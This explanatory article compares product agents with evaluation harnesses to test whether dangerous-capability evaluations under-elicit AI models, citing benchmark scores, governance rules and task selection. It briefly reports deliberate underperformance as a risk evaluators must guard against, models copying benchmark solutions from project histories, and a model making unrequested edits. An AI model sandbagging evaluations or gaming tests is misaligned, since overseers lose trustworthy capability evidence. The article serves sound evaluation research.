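# Running the same tasks through product agents and evaluation harnesses to test elicitation strength

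## What the comparison tests and what it can show

Developers and outside evaluators test powerful AI models before release to see whether they could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. Many of these tests require the model to carry out tasks on a computer over dozens or hundreds of steps. A language model only produces text, so other software, called a harness, has to give it the task, run the commands it writes and show it the results. The same model can pass a task in one harness and fail it in another.

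Evaluators usually write their own harness or use a public one. Customers often use the same model in a harness built by its developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which both write and repair software. A model together with its developer's harness is a product agent. In a cross-run, an evaluator runs the same tasks with the same model in both the product's harness and the evaluation harness, then compares the scores. If the product scores clearly higher, the evaluation harness was probably limiting the model's performance.

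### One task, step by step

Suppose the task is to repair a date library that rejects 29 February in some leap years. The harness sends the model a prompt that describes the fault and lists the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, to search the code for the word "leap". The harness runs the search in a container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer), adds the output to the history of the run and sends the history back to the model. The model's next call opens a file. A few steps later, the model changes a line and runs the library's own tests. One fails, so it changes the line again. When the model gives an agreed signal to submit its work, the harness ends the run. A separate script then runs tests that were not shown to the model and records a pass or a fail.

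The model carries nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts into the next prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) emphasize this dependence in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that every benchmark score is a joint product of model and harness, because the harness builds the model's context, handles its tool calls, checks its outputs and determines when to retry or stop. Even a small design choice in the harness can cause a task to fail. If the test log in the example ran to 5,000 lines and the harness passed on only the first 200, the line that names the error might never reach the model. The recorded "fail" would not show whether the model or the truncation caused it.

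### The harnesses that recur

ReAct is a simple loop in which an agent acts, reads the result and acts again. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete, uses a harness called ReAct for many of its measurements.

mini-SWE-agent is about as bare as such a loop can get. It comes from the team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, went through the code and found a core loop of 100 lines whose only tool was bash, the standard command line. That version picked the command out of the model's written reply and made no use of the tool-calling interface that developers build into their models. The SWE-agent project gives the advantage: the harness runs with practically any model. SWE-bench applies one configuration to all models, numbers each version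 of it, and deliberately does not tune it for higher scores. That makes mini-SWE-agent a standard harness, one that lets readers compare models fairly. Fair comparison is a different aim from finding the most a model can do, and a low score in a standard harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Terminus 2 is the standard harness for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model sends keystrokes to a live terminal session and reads the screen, so it can operate interactive programs such as debuggers.

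METR's second harness, Triframe, uses more computation on each action. As METR describes it, an advisor subagent (a separate call to a model, with its own instructions) first suggests a strategy. Several actor subagents then propose actions in parallel, several raters compare the proposals, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated action. In the leap-year task, the raters would have to rate a hasty edit above the other proposals before the harness changed the file.

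By the same account, Codex is close to ReAct, a simple loop, but with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Such a tool is typed. It takes named fields, such as the file's path, the old text and the new text, and can return an error when the old text is not in the file. With bash alone, the model has to write each edit as a shell command, where one misplaced quotation mark can spoil the file. Claude Code adds subagents, which the main loop can start to search a large codebase or plan its next steps. A subagent can read forty files and return one paragraph, which keeps the main history short. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Both also compact the history by replacing older steps with a summary when the history nears the model's context limit, which lets the run continue but loses any detail the summary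 left out.

One more difference matters for what follows. Anthropic and OpenAI optimised these harnesses for their own models, whereas METR's two are general.

### The inability argument

Evaluators care about this because developers use low scores to make inability arguments. In such an argument, a developer reasons that because a model failed at tasks resembling a dangerous activity, it cannot carry out that activity and needs no special safeguards against it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a claim of this type, that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets that threshold at a model helping as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model that crosses it needs tighter security.

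Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated evaluations in advance. If a model scores below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

This reasoning fails at its first step if elicitation is weak. If the indicative threshold is 50%, a model might score 42% in a harness that cuts off long outputs when it would have scored 58% in a better one. The group sees only the 42% and may investigate no further. Errors from a bad harness are mostly underestimates like this, which are the dangerous kind. A bad harness can easily prevent a model from showing an ability, but, leaked answers and cheating aside, it can hardly make a model pass tasks that are beyond it.

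Developers can now make fewer inability arguments. OpenAI already treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out capabilities at the higher "Critical" level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Developers can still make inability arguments for thresholds that models have not reached, and they intend to. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer's case that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

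OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. An inability argument could form part of a safety case, and reviewers would have to ask how hard the testers had tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

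### Why the product serves as a floor

Elicitation effort has no natural unit, but a product agent provides a rough benchmark. An evaluation is supposed to estimate how much a capable user could get out of the model. Customers can already use everything the product agent can do, and someone who means harm can become a customer. If the evaluation's estimate is clearly below what the product agent achieves on the same tasks, the estimate is too low, regardless of which theory of elicitation is right.

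Readers doubted METR's results because so much engineering had gone into making Claude Code and Codex good at software work. In response, METR ran both products on its tasks, and neither beat the harnesses METR already used.

The floor covers only the tasks in the comparison. A product's skill at repairing code is weak evidence of how well an evaluation drew out the model's knowledge of virology. The measured floor may also be lower than the real one. Customers mostly use these products interactively, checking and correcting the work as it goes along, while a test usually runs the agent without help, so a product that does poorly in the test may do much more for its customers. Safety filters can also lower the product's score, especially on the dangerous tasks that matter most.

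Before release, a model has no customers, so the floor is a forecast of what customers will have. The developer can check that forecast by running the new model in its product's harness, but an outside evaluator can do so only if the developer provides access.

### A lead and a tie carry different weight

Let *C* be the pass rate a model would achieve on a given set of tasks, within a given budget, in the best possible harness. Let *E* be its pass rate in the evaluation harness and *P* its pass rate in the product. Apart from chance, neither *E* nor *P* can exceed *C*. The evaluator wants to know the shortfall, *C* − *E*, but cannot observe *C*.

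If the product leads, the shortfall is at least as large as the lead:

*C* − *E* ≥ *P* − *E* > 0

With *P* at 70% and *E* at 55%, the evaluation underestimated the model's capability on those tasks by at least 15 percentage points. The underestimate may be larger, because the product may not be the best possible harness either.

If the two tie at 55%, the same inequality gives only *C* − *E* ≥ 0, which was already known before the runs. *C* could still be 56% or 85%. The evaluator learns that the evaluation harness is no worse than one other harness on these tasks, but both may be weak.

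In one of the results that Zhang and colleagues collect, revising the harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% without any change to the model. Two evaluators who had each measured 69.7% would have agreed perfectly, yet both would have understated what the model could do by more than seven points.

A tie between two harnesses is stronger evidence of good elicitation when their designs differ more. METR describes Codex as a simple loop much like ReAct, so the two may well share blind spots, and a tie between them is weaker evidence than a tie between ReAct and a very different harness. A tie is also stronger evidence when the developer has worked on the kind of task being tested. On software repair, a tie answers the objection that commercial engineers had found something the evaluators missed. That objection was weaker to begin with for a network-intrusion task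 that nobody tuned the product for, so a tie there adds less.

An evaluation harness that outperforms the product gives better evidence of strong elicitation than one that falls short, but its score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation in its own tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

### What official and company rules require

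The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, is the closest thing to a legal standard. Its safety chapter gives developers of the most capable models one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and developers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

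In Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's text, signatories promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as deliberate underperformance. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the model's expected use context, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". That context includes any integration the signatory plans or is considering for the model, as well as integrations now used for similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model could be used similarly.

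For a company that ships a coding agent, that agent is a planned integration. On a natural reading, the Code therefore asks for tools equivalent to the deployed product's, and a signatory whose evaluation harness lacks them would need to explain why. But this duty has gaps. The Code mentions scaffolding as an example of how to match the use context, and equivalent tools do not guarantee equivalent scores. Appendix 3 does not require anyone to run the product itself or to publish a comparison. The lighter tests that signatories run during development are exempt from the appendix altogether.

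Other parts of the Code support a cross-run without naming it. Evaluation teams must have enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The glossary lists rerunning an evaluation while varying individual parts of it as one way to show that a result is sound. Swapping the harness is one such variation.

OpenAI's own standard is stricter in one respect. Under its April 2025 framework, the company evaluates with the "best presently-available scaffolds", the highest-capability settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The framework does not mention Codex, but if Codex clearly outscored OpenAI's test harness on the same tasks, the harness was not the best available and the evaluation fell short of the company's own rule. The wording may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety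 rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the EU Code, repeats the point about lower bounds, but its chapter on risk assessment does not require evaluations to match the product's tools.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is looser still on this point. Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, including through capability evaluations, and to publishing the results in regular risk reports. The main text sets no standard for elicitation or the harness. It leaves legal duties that go beyond the policy to separate documents.

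Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the provisions of Appendix 3.2. Anthropic reported harness work in its cyber evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind reported it for Gemini 2.5 Pro in cybersecurity, machine-learning research and tests for deceptive alignment, with 10 to 50 parallel attempts in the cyber tests. OpenAI said it applied custom training, scaffolding and prompting to GPT-5 "where relevant", but didn't specify which evaluations received which. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

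## A first check: published scores from developers' own harnesses and from standard ones

Many models already have one published score from their developer's harness and another from a standard one. Comparing the two requires no new runs and gives an evaluator a first idea of how large a gap to expect. The best pairs come from a single team that ran both harnesses on the same tasks. Pairs from different teams are much more common, but those teams' setups also differ in ways other than the harness.

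### Six pairs from one team

The leaderboard for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench contains six pairs of the better kind. A member of the benchmark's team ran every entry, and the standard command makes five attempts at each task. In July 2026 the board had 13 entries, the newest dated 17 June. Twelve of them form the six pairs, each showing one model in its developer's product and in Terminus 2. The thirteenth is GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that appears only in Claude Code. Gemini CLI, in the table below, is Google's counterpart to Codex.

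| Model | Product harness | Score in product | Score in Terminus 2 | Product's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 | 0.4 |
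| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

The board does not define its ± figures, and a lot depends on the definition. Take GPT-5.5. If the two runs are independent, their uncertainties combine to

√(2.2² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.3 points

If the ± figures are standard errors, the 95% interval for Codex's lead is −1.2 to 11.6 points, so Codex may add nothing. If they are 95% margins, the interval is 1.9 to 8.5 points and Codex is ahead. They seem more likely to be standard errors. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with ten or fifteen attempts per task. The ± figures here are somewhat larger, as standard errors should be with only five attempts per task.

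On that reading, the product has no clear lead in any single Anthropic or OpenAI pair. But it scores higher in all four, by an average of about 4 points (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 7.3). Per-task results would allow a tighter estimate, because both harnesses attempted the same tasks. An evaluator planning a cross-run on command-line tasks should probably expect a gap of about this size, which is barely detectable for one model with five attempts per task.

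Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower in Google's own harness than in Terminus 2, the only gap whose interval excludes zero on either reading. This may be a fluke, since chance alone would produce at least one gap that extreme among six pairs about one time in six. The Terminus 2 score also looks odd, because it puts Gemini 3 Pro four points above its successor. Still, the product isn't necessarily the stronger harness just because the developer built it.

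### A third score for the same model

Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and reported 82.7%, according to the trade magazine R&D World (2026). That is 3.8 points above the score the benchmark team measured in Claude Code and 8.1 points above the score it measured in Terminus 2.

Anthropic got the higher score, 82.7%, with a mini-SWE-agent harness, not Claude Code, according to the website Agentpedia's summary of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the barest of the three harnesses, so something other than the harness probably explains the higher score. Time limits and memory are obvious possible causes, since Anthropic's later system card calls earlier versions of Terminal-Bench "very timeout- and resource-sensitive". Mistaking the 82.7% for a Claude Code score would put that product's lead over Terminus 2 at 8.1 points,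 almost twice the 4.3 that one team measured under its own conditions.

Memory use can also contribute to a harness effect. Anthropic lists the memory that the command-line program itself uses among the ways a harness could disturb the older versions. A product agent that uses a lot of memory may leave too little for the task, and Anthropic found that version 4.0 reduced this problem.

When Claude Fable 5's safety filters flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, as Anthropic explained when it launched Fable 5. This happened in 20.9% of Anthropic's Terminal-Bench trials, according to the website Digital Applied (2026), so Fable 5's reported score of 84.3% partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters lifted, scored 88.0%.

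### Developers' scores against standard harnesses

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software repairs, has the longest record of scores from different parties. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran current models through a standard harness, mini-SWE-agent, for its bash-only leaderboard. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists scores of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 75.6% for Opus 4.6 and 72.8% for GPT-5.2. At launch, the models' developers had reported 80.9%, 80.8% and 80.0%, which are higher by 4.1, 5.2 and 7.2 points.

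Those gaps are a rough upper estimate of the harness's effect, because other settings differed too. SWE-bench sets the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero wherever a model allows it, and developers usually don't. The comparison is also of little use for the newest models. Willison notes that the SWE-bench team seldom updates the leaderboard, and Anthropic already reports 95.0% for Fable 5, so a better harness could add at most five points.

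SWE-bench Pro is harder, and its public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tracks models' scores on it using Terminus 2. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex to validate its set-up. The Codex runs make it possible to split the gap between the standard-harness score and the developer's published score into two parts.

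| Model | CAIS, Terminus 2 | CAIS, Codex | Reported by OpenAI | Codex minus Terminus 2 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 14.7 | 0.3 |

CAIS ran both harnesses itself, so the fifth column mostly shows the effect of the harness. The last column shows the effect of any other differences between CAIS's and OpenAI's runs, assuming OpenAI used Codex or a harness about as good. For the two small models, the harness accounts for most of the gap. GPT-5.4 nano in Codex even beat the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2. The largest difference CAIS saw between the two harnesses was 25 points, for the older GPT-5.

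CAIS wants its dashboard to "ground AI safety discussions", but readers who took the dashboard's 37.4% as the limit of what GPT-5.4 nano can do would underestimate that limit by at least 14.7 percentage points.

The results for the Claude models were quite different. In Terminus 2, Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, close to the 51.6% Anthropic reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above Anthropic's 53.4%. These scores don't establish that Terminus 2 elicits Claude fully, because CAIS did not run Claude Code, and two parties can get similar scores when differences in their setups cancel out, such as a weaker harness with longer time limits.

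Two published scores for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code are in circulation, 49.75% and 55.4%. The first would put Claude Code slightly behind Terminus 2 and the second would put it 4 points ahead, so we can't tell from them which harness scores higher. On 731 tasks, 405 passes give 55.4%, but no whole number of passes gives 49.75%, since 363 give 49.66% and 364 give 49.79%. The 49.75% must come from a different number of tasks or from an average over several runs. An evaluator should not use either score without knowing who ran each test and with what settings.

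### Epoch AI's change of harness

Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China, by up to 15. Epoch tried three harnesses. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart in which the scores range from about 55% to 72%. Epoch considers the effect especially large for weaker models, which fits what CAIS saw with GPT-5.4 mini and nano.

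Epoch concluded that assessing what the best models can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code. It also warned that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the test.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the group then changed its own evaluation, releasing version 2.0.0 on 12 February 2026 with a new harness, new environments and new token limits (caps on how much text the model may read and write). The group re-evaluated key models and reported that their performance improved significantly. The current harness is still a simple loop, but it has bash, a text editor in Anthropic's format and a patching tool in OpenAI's format. After every turn, it shows the model how many tokens remain.

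Epoch, a careful outside group with no incentive to report low scores, had therefore been understating these models' capabilities. The change log gives no before-and-after figures, so the size of the understatement is unclear. Even with those figures, we couldn't isolate the effect of the harness, because Epoch changed three things at once. Its default graph now leaves out scores from before version 2.0.0. This is sensible, because a trend line through old and new scores would count some of the effect of Epoch's changes as improvement in the models.

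A day later Epoch added Claude Code and Codex as alternative harnesses, using Inspect-SWE, a package that runs product agents inside the evaluation framework Inspect. In March it added guards to stop its own tools from overriding the ones built into Codex. Epoch did not expect this to change existing scores, but such overrides are still a risk, because a product agent without its own editing tool differs somewhat from the actual product.

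### Other causes of a gap

Before blaming a harness for a gap between two parties' scores, an evaluator should check which tasks each party ran. According to Epoch, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. A model that passes 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% on all 500, if it would fail the 23 missing tasks, to 76.2%, if it would pass them. The effect is usually much smaller. For example, Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and removing them changes GPT-5 Mini's bash-only score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

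Limits on tokens, turns or time can matter far more. Epoch's limits are high enough that models reach them only when something has gone wrong, such as a loop, but a limit in one of OpenAI's cyber tests was too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes results from a set of 20 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, on which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI calls that score an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. The model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. An inability argument based on the first score would have missed about half of the model's demonstrated performance.

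Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks, is harder to compare because developers choose it differently. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, which tends to overstate the result a little because the scores are noisy. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card reports scores at maximum effort by default, averaged over five trials. But more effort doesn't always help. On FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalises edits outside the scope of the request, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because it made more small, unrequested changes at higher levels.

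The number of attempts behind a score also needs checking. An average over five attempts estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds, whereas a "best of" score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On SRE-Bench, which tests software reverse engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. That 12.8-point difference, with no change of harness, is larger than any product lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

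Prompts can affect the behaviour that a benchmark grades. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 made fewer out-of-scope edits when Anthropic added an instruction to be brief, but Anthropic reported scores without that instruction. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark with a message adapted from its product harness, Codex, that told the model to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless test files. OpenAI said it had not optimised the message for the benchmark. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%, and part of that lead may come from the added message.

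Finally, the API or hosting provider used to reach a model can lower its score. Epoch cites OpenAI's report that using its newer API instead of the common one raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. Many companies host open models, and some of them cut answers short or return errors that a careless evaluator would count as failures.

### What release documents disclose

The Fable 5.1 system card discloses more about the harness for some benchmarks than for others. For Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its science counterpart, Anthropic used Claude Code in a reduced configuration called "bare" mode. The company Proximal ran FrontierSWE in its own harness, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran CursorBench in the harness it ships to customers. For ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild programs from their compiled form, Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent but removed the six-hour limit and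 excluded 34 of the 200 tasks. Anthropic names no harness for SWE-bench Pro, where Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%.

Anthropic also compared its own Claude Code results with those on the public leaderboards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5, against 51.8% on the leaderboard, and 42.0% for Fable 5, against 44.5%. On the science benchmark, it measured 29.0% for Opus 5, against 30.0%, and 24.7% for Fable 5, against 21.4%. These four comparisons and the three models that CAIS ran in Codex make seven cases in which two parties probably used much the same product harness. Their scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

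As a rough guide, a gap of three or four points between scores published by different parties is weak evidence about the harness, since their scores can differ by that much even with the same harness. The 4.1-point gap between Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified score for Opus 4.5 and the bash-only score is barely larger. Gaps of 15 or 16 points, like those between OpenAI's figures for its small models and CAIS's Terminus 2 scores, are much larger and justify a cross-run.

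OpenAI discloses less about its harnesses in the Astra announcement. It says that it ran its models "in our research environment or via our API", and that production ChatGPT may behave slightly differently because its prompts and tools differ. It names no harness for Astra's 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The rival scores in the same row come from different sources. Fable 5.1's 55.8% matches Anthropic's own measurement, while Fable 5's 44.5% matches the public leaderboard.

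Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the newer model, has a benchmark table with columns for GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The notes list effort levels and whether safety filters were on, but they don't name a harness, and they refer readers to the system card for methods. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so any gap between their scores reflects the filters or chance. The gap is small on the science version of Terminal-Bench, where Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

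Published scores help least with dangerous capabilities. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the table lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, however, each lab's scores come from different tasks, so adjusting for harness, effort or limits cannot make the two numbers comparable.

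## Choosing tasks that both agents can run

Evaluators usually run the comparison on public software-engineering benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI built Claude Code and Codex for this kind of work, so the product's score should be a demanding minimum for the harness to match. A script can grade the results by running tests, so a judge's preference for one agent's style can't affect the score. Nearly all the tasks are harmless enough for a commercial product to attempt.

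SWE-bench Verified is a typical example, with tasks that work much like the leap-year repair. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) describe the skills it tests as the kind that tools like Cursor and Claude Code require.

Some tasks that look harmless still trigger a product's safety filters. ProgramBench tests whether agents can rebuild compiled programs, which is difficult but ordinary engineering. Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Claude Fable 5 because the model's cyber filters block that category of task. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals. It is worth trying every candidate task once in the product before settling on a set.

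### Which tasks can reveal a gap

A gap between two harnesses comes entirely from tasks on which their pass rates differ. Tasks that both always pass, or both always fail, only dilute it. If a fraction *w* of the tasks could go either way, and the harnesses' pass rates differ by *g* on those, the measured gap is

*d* = *w* × *g*

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and both harnesses pass the same 460 every time. On the 40 harder tasks, one harness passes 15 and the other passes 20. Their totals are 475 and 480, or 95% and 96%, which most readers would call a tie. On the hard tasks alone, the scores are 37.5% and 50%. A dangerous-capability evaluation made up of tasks that hard, run with the weaker harness, could understate the model's ability by 12.5 points, even though the harnesses differ by only one point on the full benchmark.

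The gap between models was also smaller on easier tasks. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both in Claude Code, were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the Terminal-Bench team measured a 12.7-point gap on the harder version 3.0.

Tasks with leaked solutions act like easy tasks. A model that remembers a fix only has to find the right file and type the change, which it can do even in a poor harness. If the model remembers the fixes for 60% of the tasks and the harnesses differ by 10 points on the rest, the measured gap across all tasks is 4 points. Faulty tests also shrink the gap, because a task whose tests reject correct work usually fails in both harnesses.

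A task set can also be too hard, so the right choice depends on the model. GLM 5.2 solved only 5.1% of Terminal-Bench 3.0. A better harness would add little to that score unless the harness was the main reason the model failed. Terminal-Bench 2.1 would suit a model of that strength much better.

Keeping only the tasks that the evaluation harness failed in a trial run biases the comparison against it if the trial run also counts as its result. Suppose the model passes each task half the time in either harness. On the tasks kept, the evaluation harness would score 0% and the product about 50%, though the two are equally good. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the tasks with a third harness or a slightly older model, then running both harnesses afresh.

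### SWE-bench Verified

Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so a better harness could hardly raise its score. The benchmark used to be more sensitive to the choice of harness. Brand and Denain cite a custom harness that raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

The remaining failures may not be good evidence about the model either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for extra features because the original programmer had fixed several bugs at once and the task described only one.

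That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI called them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. But a score of 95.5% leaves only 22 or 23 failures, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Either the reviewers were too harsh or the model had some information about what the hidden tests checked.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's judgment of the tasks is too harsh. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that only 5–10% of the tasks were invalid. METR had project maintainers review rejected patches for 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch for just one. However, METR's sample was small and did not single out the tasks that models persistently fail, which is where OpenAI found the faults.

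The evidence for memorization is more direct. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited the bug report and the new pattern for valid usernames. In another test, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, it drew on Django's release notes in its reasoning to guess at a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not.

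OpenAI concluded that models which had seen the tasks in training were more likely to pass, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem. *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's gains on SWE-bench persisted however strictly possibly memorised tasks were filtered out. This supports the claim that newer models are better at the work, but it doesn't help a cross-run much, because both harnesses use the same model and benefit from whatever it has memorised.

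The tests can also be too lenient. METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches and found that they would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Two harnesses could therefore get the same test score even if one produced much better code.

A tie on SWE-bench Verified provides almost no evidence about the quality of a frontier model's harness. A large gap would still deserve attention, since saturation and memorization mostly make gaps smaller.

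### SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its makers took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes this as a legal deterrent against training on the code. OpenAI's memory test still found some leakage, though less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

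The top score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it.

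Claude Fable 5.1 scores 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which leaves about 137 tasks unsolved. Both reviews judged more tasks than that to be broken, so most of the unsolved tasks could be ones that no harness would help with. The benchmark remains more useful for weaker models, such as the small GPT-5.4 models whose scores rose by more than 12 points when CAIS switched them to Codex.

Agents can also find some of the fixes during a run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

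### Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its successors

The top scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are already close to the maximum. In October 2026, the *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard from Vals AI, an independent testing company, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%, both in the Terminus 2 harness. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so a better harness could solve only about 11 more.

Terminal-Bench's history shows how much faulty tasks can distort a harness comparison. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine relied on outside software that had since changed, and eight allowed too little time, memory or computing power for a valid solution. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query when the tests expected Spark SQL.

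*Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, lists scores before and after the repairs for seven models, each run in two harnesses. Subtracting the Terminus 2 score from the product's score gives the product's lead.

| Model | Product | Lead on 2.0 (points) | Lead on 2.1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 20.9 | 22.5 |
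| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | −4.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | −4.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | −1.7 | −3.6 |

The average lead grew from 6.1 to 10.7 points, and the order of the harnesses reversed for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An evaluator who ran Opus 4.6 on version 2.0 would have concluded that Terminus 2 elicited more from the model than Claude Code did. Some of the change may be due to chance, newer versions of the products, or tight memory limits that hurt the products more.

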